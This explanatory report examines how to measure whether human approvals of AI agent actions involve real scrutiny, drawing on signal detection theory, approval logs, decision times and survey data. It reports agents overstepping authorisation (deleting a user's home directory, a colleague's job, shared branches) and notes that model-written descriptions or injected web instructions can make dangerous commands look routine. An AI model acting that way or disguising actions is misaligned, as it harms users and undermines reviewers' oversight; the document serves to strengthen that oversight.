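# Measuring whether human approvals of AI agent actions reflect real scrutiny

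## What would show that an approval was more than a click?

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine language models with ordinary software to call and execute external tools. Such a tool may be a command line, a web browser or an email account, so an agent's mistakes can delete files or send private data to strangers. A common safeguard is to stop the agent before certain actions and send an approval request to a reviewer, who allows or refuses the action. The reviewer may be a developer at a laptop or an employee working through a queue of requests.

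Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent prompts of this kind at least some of the time. Automated checks have since taken over some of the reviewing. In August 2026 Anthropic made one such check the default on several plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

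An approval works as a safeguard only if the reviewer would probably have refused a bad action. This is hard to check because it is a claim about something that did not happen.

### What the reviewer sees and what the log keeps

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a typical approval request. The request has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands) and gives a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. The question "Do you want to proceed?" follows, with four answers: yes; yes, and stop asking about commands of this form; yes, and pass later decisions to the automated check; and no.

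Running a project's tests is usually harmless, but `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` can delete a user's personal files. Willison (2025) quoted this command after Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. `rm` deletes, and `-rf` makes it delete whole folders without asking for confirmation. The first three items are ordinary project folders, but the last, `~/`, is the user's entire home directory.

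Suppose the command arrived in an approval request with the description "Remove old test folders". A reviewer who read the description and only the first half of the command would see nothing wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software that surrounds a model, warns that a dangerous command can come with a reassuring description because the model writes the description. Invisible characters, or characters that change the direction of the text, can also disguise the command itself.

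A log of approvals records that the reviewer pressed "yes", but the entry is the same whether they read every character, glanced at the description, or hit the key by accident. In *System security failure*, a post on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, someone whose agent had run a command to delete the home directory admitted having "fat fingered accept". Many developers do not keep a log at all. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did. The finished code cannot replace a log, because a command that reads a password file may leave no trace in it.

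One could ask reviewers how carefully they read requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) did so in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the part about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Developers who reviewed code carefully did not reliably review actions carefully too. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance.

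Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. Even so, enough respondents admitted to not looking that no one can safely assume an approval involved scrutiny. Neither survey could measure how many bad actions were approved.

### The reviewer as a detector

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed studying human overseers with signal detection theory. This framework from psychology and statistics applies when someone must sort cases into two classes using uncertain evidence, as when a doctor decides whether a scan shows disease. For approval requests, the classes are bad and acceptable actions.

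A workable definition of a bad action is one that the person responsible would not have let run if they had known all the relevant facts. The text of a command rarely shows whether an action is bad. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from an internal log of incidents. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and it set about deleting branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. Deleting a job or a branch is routine, but these deletions were bad because they went beyond what the user had authorised.

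Every request then falls into one of four cells:

| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad action** | Hit | Miss |
| **Acceptable action** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The *detection rate* is the share of bad actions that the reviewer refuses. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer refuses. *Prevalence* is the share of all requests that are bad. Writing D, F and p for these three quantities, the approval rate is

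approval rate = 1 − pD − (1 − p)F

A log gives the left-hand side of the equation but none of the three quantities on the right. In the table, it fills in the column totals and leaves the rows blank.

A small invented case makes the consequences visible. Four reviewers each answer 1,000 requests, of which 20 are bad, a prevalence of 2%.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions refused (of 20) | 16 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
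| Acceptable actions refused (of 980) | 34 | 49 | 152 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 3.5% | 5% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 96.2% | 93.2% | 84.7% | 98% |
| d′ | 2.66 | 0 | 2.66 | undefined |

Ana and Ben have the same approval rate, but Ana stops most of the bad actions, while Ben refuses one request in twenty regardless of what it contains. Dan approves everything and has the highest share of correct decisions of the four. When bad actions are rare, a reviewer can score high on plain accuracy by approving every request without looking at it.

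The bottom row separates the ability to tell bad from good from a general readiness to refuse. The theory supposes that each request gives the reviewer some impression of danger, stronger on average for bad actions but with overlap between the classes, and that the reviewer refuses whenever the impression passes a threshold. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. As Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets out, the formula is

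d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the detection rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. For Ana, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.035) is −1.82, so d′ is 2.66. Ben's two rates are equal and his d′ is zero.

Carla distinguishes good actions from bad ones exactly as well as Ana but has a lower threshold for refusing. She stops three more bad actions than Ana but also makes 118 more needless refusals. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm a missed bad action does, which d′ does not measure. A manager could get Ana to behave like Carla by changing her instructions or incentives, but Ben would need to start examining the actions he is asked to approve.

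The measure works poorly for Dan, who refuses nothing, because a rate of exactly zero has no z-score. The usual repair, which Wixted describes, replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of items. With 20 bad requests and 980 acceptable ones, this would give Dan a d′ of about 1.3 even though he distinguishes nothing, purely because of the unequal numbers of bad and acceptable requests. For a reviewer who almost never refuses, it is better to report the raw count, which for Dan is 0 of 20 bad requests refused.

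### Looking without seeing, and being right without looking

Detection is a result that can be counted, while scrutiny is the process of examining a request closely enough that a bad action would have a real chance of being refused. A reviewer who approves `npm test` without reading it makes the right decision, because the action is harmless, but the approval is still a rubber stamp.

A reviewer can also look hard and still miss an error. For the user who said "cancel my job", the approval request might show a command and a job number but not who owns the job. A reviewer could study that request for a minute and still approve deleting a colleague's work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, the overseer's ability to identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

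*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four things an effective overseer must have: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For approval requests, this means the overseer must be able to stop the action, be able to find out what it would do, stay attentive enough to act on that knowledge, and want to do the job properly. A "no" button gives the overseer causal power but does little to provide the other three.

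Simple arithmetic shows why a detection rate alone cannot say which of these is missing. Let s be the share of bad requests that the reviewer scrutinises, k the chance that scrutiny exposes the problem, and g the chance that the reviewer refuses without looking. Then

detection rate = s × k + (1 − s) × g

If g is zero, a detection rate of 40% could come from a reviewer who examines 40% of requests and recognises every bad action among them, or from one who examines every request but recognises only 40% of the bad actions. Shorter sessions might help the first reviewer. The second needs better information or more training, and it would be unjust to reprimand them for carelessness.

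The reverse inference is safer, because a detection rate far above the false alarm rate, like Ana's 80% against 3.5%, is extremely unlikely to come from indiscriminate clicking. She almost certainly noticed something about the requests, even if it was only that some contained `rm`.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. A reviewer who has approved a hundred harmless requests tends to give the next one less attention, whatever it contains.

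Software companies call the result approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, called it a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. A third of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

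Approval rates may also rise because reviewers learn that an agent is dependable and relax for good reason. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code written by agents, weighs this explanation against habituation. Both processes raise the approval rate, so Anthropic's figure of 97% of permission prompts approved in Claude Code is compatible with either. But when an agent requests a bad action, a habituated reviewer is likely to approve it, while one whose trust is well founded should still notice a request that does not fit the task.

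Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take a harder line in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that current agent design itself damages oversight and that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue a task and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces steps faster than anyone can follow, so approving becomes routine. With less practice at the underlying work, the user also loses the skill needed to spot errors, which is the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. They also describe a feedback loop in which, if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next system, approvals from tired users will reward confident, skimmable summaries that invite even less scrutiny.

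They expect some readers to object that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that the two differ because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, arguing that explanations require the attention of people who are already tired and can create misplaced trust.

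The slogan overstates the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Much of that evidence comes from older forms of automation, studies of chatbots and essay writing, and developers' accounts of their experience. The more modest claim, that having a person in the loop does not make oversight reliable, holds even without this evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues also treat the quality of oversight as something an organisation can measure, while warning that such measurement is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the metric instead of doing the job. The available evidence is of four kinds:

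- Ordinary work leaves traces, chiefly approval rates and decision times, which are cheap to collect and open to several readings.
- Observation of conduct records whether the reviewer did what an examination requires, such as opening the file that a command would change.
- Re-review gives a sample of approved actions a second, more careful examination, and so estimates how many of the approvals were misses.
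- Seeded test items are known-bad requests, with their effects disabled, that a tester places among real ones to measure the detection rate directly, much as threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons into airport X-ray images.

A tester who plants bad requests also has to count how often the same reviewer refuses acceptable ones. Otherwise, a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. Wixted describes testing only one class of item as a surprisingly common mistake.

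## What can approval and rejection rates reveal?

Anyone who keeps a log of reviewers' answers can compute an approval rate, which makes it the cheapest evidence to start with. With p for prevalence, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, as before,

approval rate = 1 − [pD + (1 − p)F]

Suppose 1% of requests are bad and two reviewers, Eva and Finn, each refuse 2% of acceptable actions. Eva also refuses 90% of bad actions, while Finn refuses only 10%. Out of 1,000 requests, each refuses about 20 acceptable actions. Eva refuses 9 of the 10 bad ones and Finn refuses 1, so their approval rates are 97.1% and 97.9%. Finn approves nine times as many bad actions as Eva, but their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point.

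The gap is small because raising the detection rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only p, here one percentage point. A slight difference in caution can hide it. If Finn refused 2.8% of acceptable actions instead of 2%, his approval rate would match Eva's. Even if their false alarm rates were identical, an analyst would need about 5,900 decisions from each of them for an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level.

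A high overall approval rate alone cannot show whether a reviewer is paying attention. It can show that the reviewer missed bad actions only when refusals are rarer than bad actions. If 1% of requests are bad and a reviewer refuses 0.4% of requests, the reviewer has stopped at most 40% of the bad ones. This calculation requires an estimate, from outside the approval log, of the share of requests that are bad.

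Legal scholars face the same problem with search warrants. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) reports that judges in Utah approved 93% of more than 33,000 applications on first submission and 98% eventually. Either police almost never submit inadequate applications, or judges miss some of the inadequate ones. The researchers think judges do miss some, but they had no measure of the quality of all the applications, so they accept that calling the rate "too high" or "just right" is subjective. Utah's judiciary disputes their data and methods (KSL NewsRadio, *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026).

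### Permission prompts and plans in Claude Code

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It argued that such a high rate "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively", though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, careful users would approve nearly all prompts too. Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

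The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret because the requests that reach users change. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. When rules remove harmless commands, the remaining requests are riskier on average, which should lower the approval rate. The rate should also fall when users who would have approved everything turn the prompts off. It would rise if the agent became more dependable or if users became more careless.

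Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it edits any code. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single permission requests, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. Users may instead reject more plans because plans more often need changing. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the standard plan prompt offers two ways to approve and one way to refuse, "No, keep planning", after which the user tells Claude what to change. Refusing is therefore the ordinary way to ask for even a small revision. A user who asks for two revisions and then approves has rejected two of three plans without finding anything dangerous.

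Plans also contain more to object to. If a plan had 16 separate steps, and a user objected to each step 3% of the time, the same rate at which they refuse single commands, they would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Real steps are not independent, but the whole gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands could arise even if users were equally likely to object to each step and each command.

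The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some support to the rival explanation. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers can spot misunderstandings and poor approaches by reading the agent's plan.

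The 39% rate for plans shows that many users read them closely enough to want something different, but not that they read commands less carefully. Independent judges could test this by examining a sample of both and counting how many needed changing. If about 39% of the plans and 3% of the commands did, equal scrutiny could explain both rates.

### Oversight without a refusal

Reviewers can influence an action without refusing it. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on secret surveillance applications, approves almost all of them, and critics have called it a rubber stamp. In its *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, the court objected that approval statistics leave out applications that the government altered or withheld, often after hearing that a judge would not approve them. Over three months in 2013, 24.4% of matters ended with substantive changes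 to the information the government gave or the powers it received. Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* reports that Judge James Boasberg, who served on the court, later put the share that needed modification at about 20%. These figures come from the court itself and don't establish whether it demanded the right changes, but they show that reviewers can approve nearly every application and still examine them closely.

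People who supervise agents can also intervene by interrupting them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. Some of them surely do, but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and few of the common reasons involved danger.

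Users refuse actions for different reasons, so refusals need interpreting. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. Logging that distinction would help an analyst separate safety objections from changes of mind.

### Breakdowns that carry more information

Suppose someone who cannot see the reviewers' answers sorts requests by risk, and 20% of the high-risk group are bad. Eva and Finn keep their earlier detection and false alarm rates. The table also pairs each of them with a colleague who has identical rates but makes mistakes independently.

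| | Eva (catches 90%) | Finn (catches 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, all requests | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Approval rate, high-risk requests | 80.4% | 96.4% |
| Chance of approving 30 high-risk requests in a row | 0.1% | 33% |
| Requests on which the colleague gives the same answer | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Share of refused requests that the colleague also refuses | 29.5% | 2.4% |

*Risk level.* A reviewer who examines requests should refuse more of them as the risk rises, while one who doesn't will approve at much the same rate whatever the risk. Among high-risk requests, the gap between the two grows from 0.8 points to 16.

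An average approval rate can obscure large differences between actions. In one condition of an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry answered a request for each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Participants approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others, or about 73% overall. Among the seven, approval ranged from 88% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight to 21% for announcing publicly that the user was travelling. It is hard to answer this selectively without reading the requests. Participants may have thought the airport call was helpful, so approving it was not necessarily careless.

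Yan also found that the permission system affects the approval rate. Some participants first wrote their own rules for when the agent should ask permission, and they approved 67% of the out-of-scope requests that reached them. Their rules had already blocked some out-of-scope actions and allowed others. When those are included, 60% of out-of-scope actions ran, compared with 40% for participants who answered every request. Differences in approval rates between teams with different permission settings may therefore reflect the settings more than the reviewers.

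Developers give mixed accounts of how they treat risk. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% said they often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so they report some extra caution when the stakes are higher. But the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven action types. A log sorted by risk could show whether reviewers refuse more often where failures would do the most harm. However, a reviewer who refuses every command containing `rm` and reads nothing else could still look careful in such a log.

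*Spread between reviewers.* If a queue assigns requests at random, equally careful reviewers should have similar approval rates. With 500 requests each and a true rate of 97%, most reviewers would fall between about 95.5% and 98.5% by chance. Someone who approved all 500 would be an outlier worth a closer look. However, a narrow spread doesn't show that reviewers are careful, because it also appears when everyone approves requests without checking them.

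Differences in reviewers' temperament will widen the spread of approval rates. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while the type of activity explained 2.1%. Comparing approval rates also requires comparable requests. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that ordinary US courts refused only five of 13,593 wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012, an approval rate of 99.96%. The surveillance court's 99% rate is lower, but that suggests stricter review only if both kinds of court received applications of similar quality.

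*Unbroken runs.* A long run of approvals on ordinary requests is weak evidence of poor scrutiny, because Eva would approve any given hundred without a refusal about 5% of the time, and Finn 12%. A run on high-risk requests is much stronger evidence. Thirty approvals in a row would be about 230 times as likely from Finn as from Eva.

*Habituation at the Gate* reports that people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests became more likely to approve them over time. The increase was similar for different agents, which fits a change in the reviewers better than an improvement in one agent. If a reviewer's approval rate rises equally at every level of risk, habituation is a likelier explanation than well-founded trust. A reviewer who is still paying attention should approve less often if an update makes the agent less reliable.

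*Agreement.* Two people who judge the same request separately will usually agree simply because both usually approve. Eva and her colleague agree on 95.9% of requests, as do Finn and his. A more useful measure is how often one person refuses a request that the other has refused, which is 29.5% of the time for Eva's pair and 2.4% for Finn's, barely more than chance. Even high agreement on refusals can mislead if both reviewers rely on the same crude rule.

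### When checking less makes sense

Finn may be responding sensibly to how rarely anything goes wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks drafts written by AI and wants to minimise the total time lost, including time lost to missed errors. A share q of drafts contain an error. Checking for V minutes finds an error that is there with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. Repairing an error costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. Checking is worth starting only if q exceeds

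q† = κ / (c − R)

and above that threshold the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†). In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%. If 1% of drafts contained errors, the ideal worker would check each for about 50 seconds and catch 15% of the errors. At 10% they would check for 12 minutes and catch 92%. A detection rate close to Finn's could thus be the best choice for a well-informed person with these costs.

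The argument applies to approval requests only where its assumptions hold. If a mistake could destroy a month's work, say 10,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.05%, so by the same reasoning a glance is enough for `npm test`, but a command that changes a live database needs a careful look. Often the mistake harms someone else, and then a reviewer who counts only their own time will check too little. The model also treats errors as random, but an attacker who hides instructions in a web page can make the agent request an action that looks routine.

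The reviewer also has to know the error rate. Lijo calculates that a worker must check about 3/q† drafts in a row without finding an error, 352 in the example, before they can stop checking and be 95% confident that errors are rarer than the threshold, q†. Drafts approved without being checked do not count towards that total. Someone who stops checking too early may never learn that they were wrong unless the damage becomes visible.

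Lijo tested the effect of false confidence on AI reviewers, not people. A language model checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The model let no wrong figures through when its instructions gave the true error rate. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up far fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs.

### Why a rejection quota would backfire

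A manager alarmed by a 97% approval rate might require reviewers to refuse at least 5% of requests. Eva, who refuses 29 out of 1,000, would need 21 more refusals. She approved only one bad action, so at least 20 of the extra refusals would block acceptable work. Finn would need 29 more. If he picked them at random from the requests he had been approving, he would catch about 0.25 more bad actions on average. Both would then have a 95% approval rate, which would remove even the small difference between their rates.

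De Figueiredo and colleagues considered whether judges might deny some warrants at random to keep the police honest, but dismissed the idea as implausible. A rejection quota would give reviewers a motive to refuse actions at random. It would also penalise good judgement, because a reviewer who would otherwise refuse all ten bad actions and nothing else would have to block 40 acceptable ones to meet the quota.

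## What does the time taken to decide reveal?

Eva and Finn have almost the same approval rate, but they might take very different amounts of time to answer. Anyone can compute those times from a log that records when each request appeared and when the reviewer answered it. One firm inference from these times is that a reviewer who approved a request faster than anyone could read it did not read it.

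### How fast can someone read a request?

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute. At the average speed, a 60-word approval request takes about 15 seconds to read.

Brysbaert also reports older estimates of how fast people skim a text for its ideas and scan it for particular words, and cites a review that concluded nobody can read faster than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding.

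| | Words per minute | Time for 60 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the normal range | 175 | 21 seconds |
| Average | 238 | 15 seconds |
| Fast end of the normal range | 300 | 12 seconds |
| Skimming | 450 | 8 seconds |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 5.5 seconds |
| Severe loss of understanding beyond here | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds |

Fifteen seconds is an average, so a manager who treated it as the minimum would wrongly accuse about half of careful readers of skimming. A minimum of three or four seconds is much safer. It would catch someone who approved after two seconds, who can't have read all 60 words, but it would miss someone who skimmed them and approved after nine.

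These speeds come from ordinary prose. Commands and file paths are probably slower to read, because a single character can change what they do.

Even a two-second approval can have an innocent explanation. A developer who has run `npm test` a thousand times recognises it at a glance. Someone who has watched the agent work, or has just told it which command to run, already knows most of the request when the prompt appears. Others look only for signs of danger, such as `rm` or the name of a live database. This can stop some bad actions, though it would not have helped with the agent that tried to cancel the wrong job. A very fast approval is therefore much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping when the request was long, unfamiliar and risky.

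A reviewer's total time for a day is harder to explain away than the time taken on a single decision. If a reviewer had the queue open for ten minutes in a day and approved 200 requests of 60 words each, they could have read at most about 40 of them at the average reading speed, and fewer if they spent any of that time looking elsewhere.

An analyst can also check whether a reviewer takes longer over longer requests. At 238 words per minute, a 20-word request takes about 5 seconds to read and a 200-word request takes about 50. A reviewer who spends four seconds on each is not reading the longer one in full.

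### Waiting, on screen, or being read

Suppose an agent sends a request at 10:00. The reviewer opens it at 10:42, reads it for 20 seconds, takes a phone call and approves it at 10:47. The queue time is 42 minutes, the time on screen is 5 minutes and the active review time is 20 seconds. A log that keeps only the first and last timestamps shows 47 minutes, which could look like long deliberation. A pull request can likewise wait for days before someone reviews it for a minute.

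Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues (2025), in *World of ScoreCraft*, ran into this problem when they timed 16 sleep technologists assigning a sleep stage to each 30-second stretch of a recording. They took the gap between consecutive answers as the decision time. Typical gaps were about 2 seconds, but the researchers removed 598 much longer ones as outliers, which averaged 3,211 seconds. With these included, the average for all 9,158 answers would have been about three and a half minutes. The reported mean and standard deviation imply that a single gap of about 22 days caused nearly all of the excess, presumably because someone took a break between sessions. The median is a better summary of approval times because such a gap hardly changes it.

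Software can record other signals to narrow down the active part:

- *Window focus* shows whether the approval window was the active one. A reviewer with two monitors can read a window that is not in focus, and can leave a focused one unattended.
- *Scrolling* shows which parts of a long request appeared on the screen. If the dangerous line was below the visible part and the reviewer never scrolled, they cannot have seen it there.
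- *Expanding details or opening the changed file* takes a deliberate click. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines a change adds and removes, reported approving four of the seven types of action without close review less often, destructive commands among them. But those who consulted documentation more often reported letting agents read sensitive files without close review.
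- *Eye tracking* comes closest to observing reading itself. The eyes rest on one spot for about a fifth to a quarter of a second and take in seven or eight letters clearly, according to estimates that Brysbaert cites. A tracker could therefore show whether a reviewer's gaze ever reached the `~/` at the end of a deletion command, though not whether they understood it. It also needs a camera pointed at the reviewer's face, which makes the privacy objections to such monitoring especially acute.

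All of these signals are better at ruling scrutiny out than at establishing it.

A lawsuit in Florida shows how people may use such records after something goes wrong. A radiologist had allegedly missed bleeding around the brain of a man who later died. The ACR Bulletin (2020), a magazine of the American College of Radiology, reports that the family's lawyer obtained a log of the radiologist's keystrokes. It showed that the radiologist spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on 691 CT images, or about half a second per image. The lawyer used this to argue that the radiologist had been careless, and the case settled for $2 million.

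The magazine's author, Michael Raskin, objects that radiologists scroll through scans much as people watch a film, looking for a sudden change, so an average time per image doesn't describe how they work. He adds that no standard exists for how long a scan should take, and that nobody would have raised the half-second figure if the radiologist had not made an error. Approval logs can be misused in the same way. If an investigator examines only the approval that led to a disaster, the three seconds spent on it may look damning, even though the reviewer also spent three seconds on each of thousands of harmless requests of the same kind.

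### How test researchers identify rapid guessing

Researchers who study educational tests have a similar problem. When a test has no consequences for the people taking it, some of them click through without trying. The researchers call an answer a *rapid guess* if it came too quickly for the person to have considered the question.

*Testing the Within-State Distribution in Mixture Models for Responses and Response Times* traces one way of finding rapid guesses to work by Schnipke and Scrams in 1997. The method treats the recorded times as a blend of two overlapping groups, one of rapid guesses and one of real attempts. With π for the share of rapid guesses, the density of answers at time t is

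f(t) = π f_fast(t) + (1 − π) f_slow(t)

Researchers often assume that each group is log-normal, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. A computer finds the share, the two averages and the two spreads that fit the data best. The probability that an answer given at time t was a rapid guess is then

P(fast | t) = π f_fast(t) / f(t)

Suppose the approval times in a log fall into two groups. The fast group has 60% of the approvals and a median of 1.5 seconds, and the slow group has the rest and a median of 12 seconds. Both have a standard deviation of 0.6 in log time. An approval that takes about 4.5 seconds is then equally likely to belong to either group. One that takes 3 seconds has a 92% chance of belonging to the fast group, and one that takes 6 seconds has a 17% chance. A 4.5-second cut-off would put about 4% of all approvals in the wrong group.

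In 2005, Wise and Kong used such cut-offs to give each person a score. An answer counts as 1 if it was slower than the cut-off for its question and 0 if it was faster. The average of these values is the person's *response-time effort*. A reviewer with 140 of 200 approvals above the cut-off would score 0.70.

Wu and colleagues used a two-group model to screen respondents to their own survey of developers. The median time in a pilot was 24 minutes, so they first considered excluding anyone who took less than half that. They then noticed that the completion times of 379 responses from social media and referrals formed two clusters. Two log-normal groups fitted these times better than one by 121 points on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters; a difference above 10 counts as very strong. A response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group.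 The researchers excluded all responses from this channel that took under 13 minutes, which removed 251, or two thirds. They had no independent way to confirm that all 251 people had been careless.

Errors of this kind are unavoidable when the groups overlap. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, simulated 4,680 sets of conditions in which they knew which answers were rapid guesses. A method based on log-normal mixtures was the most dependable of the five they compared. When 10% of answers were rapid guesses and the two groups' response times were far apart, it misclassified 1.8% of all answers. When the rapid guessers had glanced at the question first, which brought their times closer to the others', it misclassified 6.7%. Nearly all of these errors were rapid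 guesses counted as real attempts, so the method missed about two thirds of the rapid guesses. Even the best possible cut-off would have missed more than half of them.

An analyst could apply the method to approval logs as follows:

1. Use active review time, or the nearest available measure, and leave out queue time.
2. Compare like with like. Everyone who takes a test answers the same questions, so researchers can set a cut-off for each one. Approval requests vary, so the analyst would have to group them by type and length.
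3. Fit one group and then two, and set no cut-off unless two fit clearly better.
4. Estimate the share of fast approvals for each reviewer instead of labelling single approvals as careless.

People also differ in their natural speed. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* describes a method for finding careless answers in surveys. The method estimates each respondent's speed separately from their attentiveness, because a quick reader would otherwise look inattentive.

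A more serious difference is that test researchers can check their cut-offs. People who guess on a four-option question are right about a quarter of the time, so if answers faster than the cut-off are right no more often than that, they were probably guesses. Approval logs have no answer key, so this check isn't possible. The fast group will include both rubber stamps and approvals from people who recognised a familiar command, and the model cannot separate them. If a fast group still appears among long, unfamiliar, high-risk requests, most of it is probably rubber-stamping, because reviewers are unlikely to have recognised those requests.

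### Do faster decisions miss more?

A pilot experiment first measured how long each of five radiologists usually took to read abdominal and pelvic CT scans. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at their normal speed and another 12 of similar complexity twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at the faster speed (p = 0.032). Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

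With so few scans, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. Because the experimenters set the speed themselves, the result is still good evidence that hurrying causes misses. But it does not show that naturally fast people miss more than naturally slow ones. Raskin says there is no valid evidence that fast radiologists are reckless or that slow ones are more careful.

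In records of everyday work, errors can even go with slower decisions. A team led by Vladimir Ivanovic compared brain and spine scans that contained a diagnostic error with up to two error-free scans each, of the same type and read by the same radiologist. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* reports that the scans with errors had taken longer and came from busier shifts. The most likely explanation is that difficult scans take longer and cause more errors. The measure of time was also crude. Medical Xpress (2023) explains that the clock started when the radiologist finished the previous report, so it would have counted any interruption in between. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) reports that a two-year study at a London teaching hospital found that speed mattered less than other human and technical factors.

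Hard requests take longer to review, so an analyst who simply compared fast approvals with slow ones might find more bad actions among the slow ones. It is better to compare each decision time with the reviewer's usual pace on similar requests.

Holm and colleagues' study of sleep technologists is the closest parallel to approving a machine's proposal. Each technologist labelled the same hour of sleep, recorded with two kinds of equipment, in two rounds a week apart. In one round, half of the stretches of sleep came with a recommended label, and the researchers had deliberately made a fifth of these recommendations wrong. They counted a label as accurate if it matched the one chosen by a majority of the technologists.

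| | No recommendation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, standard equipment | 85.4% | 90.8% | 82.1% |
| Accuracy, equipment worn at home | 81.5% | 88.0% | 74.2% |
| Average time per decision | 2.0 seconds | 1.9 to 2.1 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

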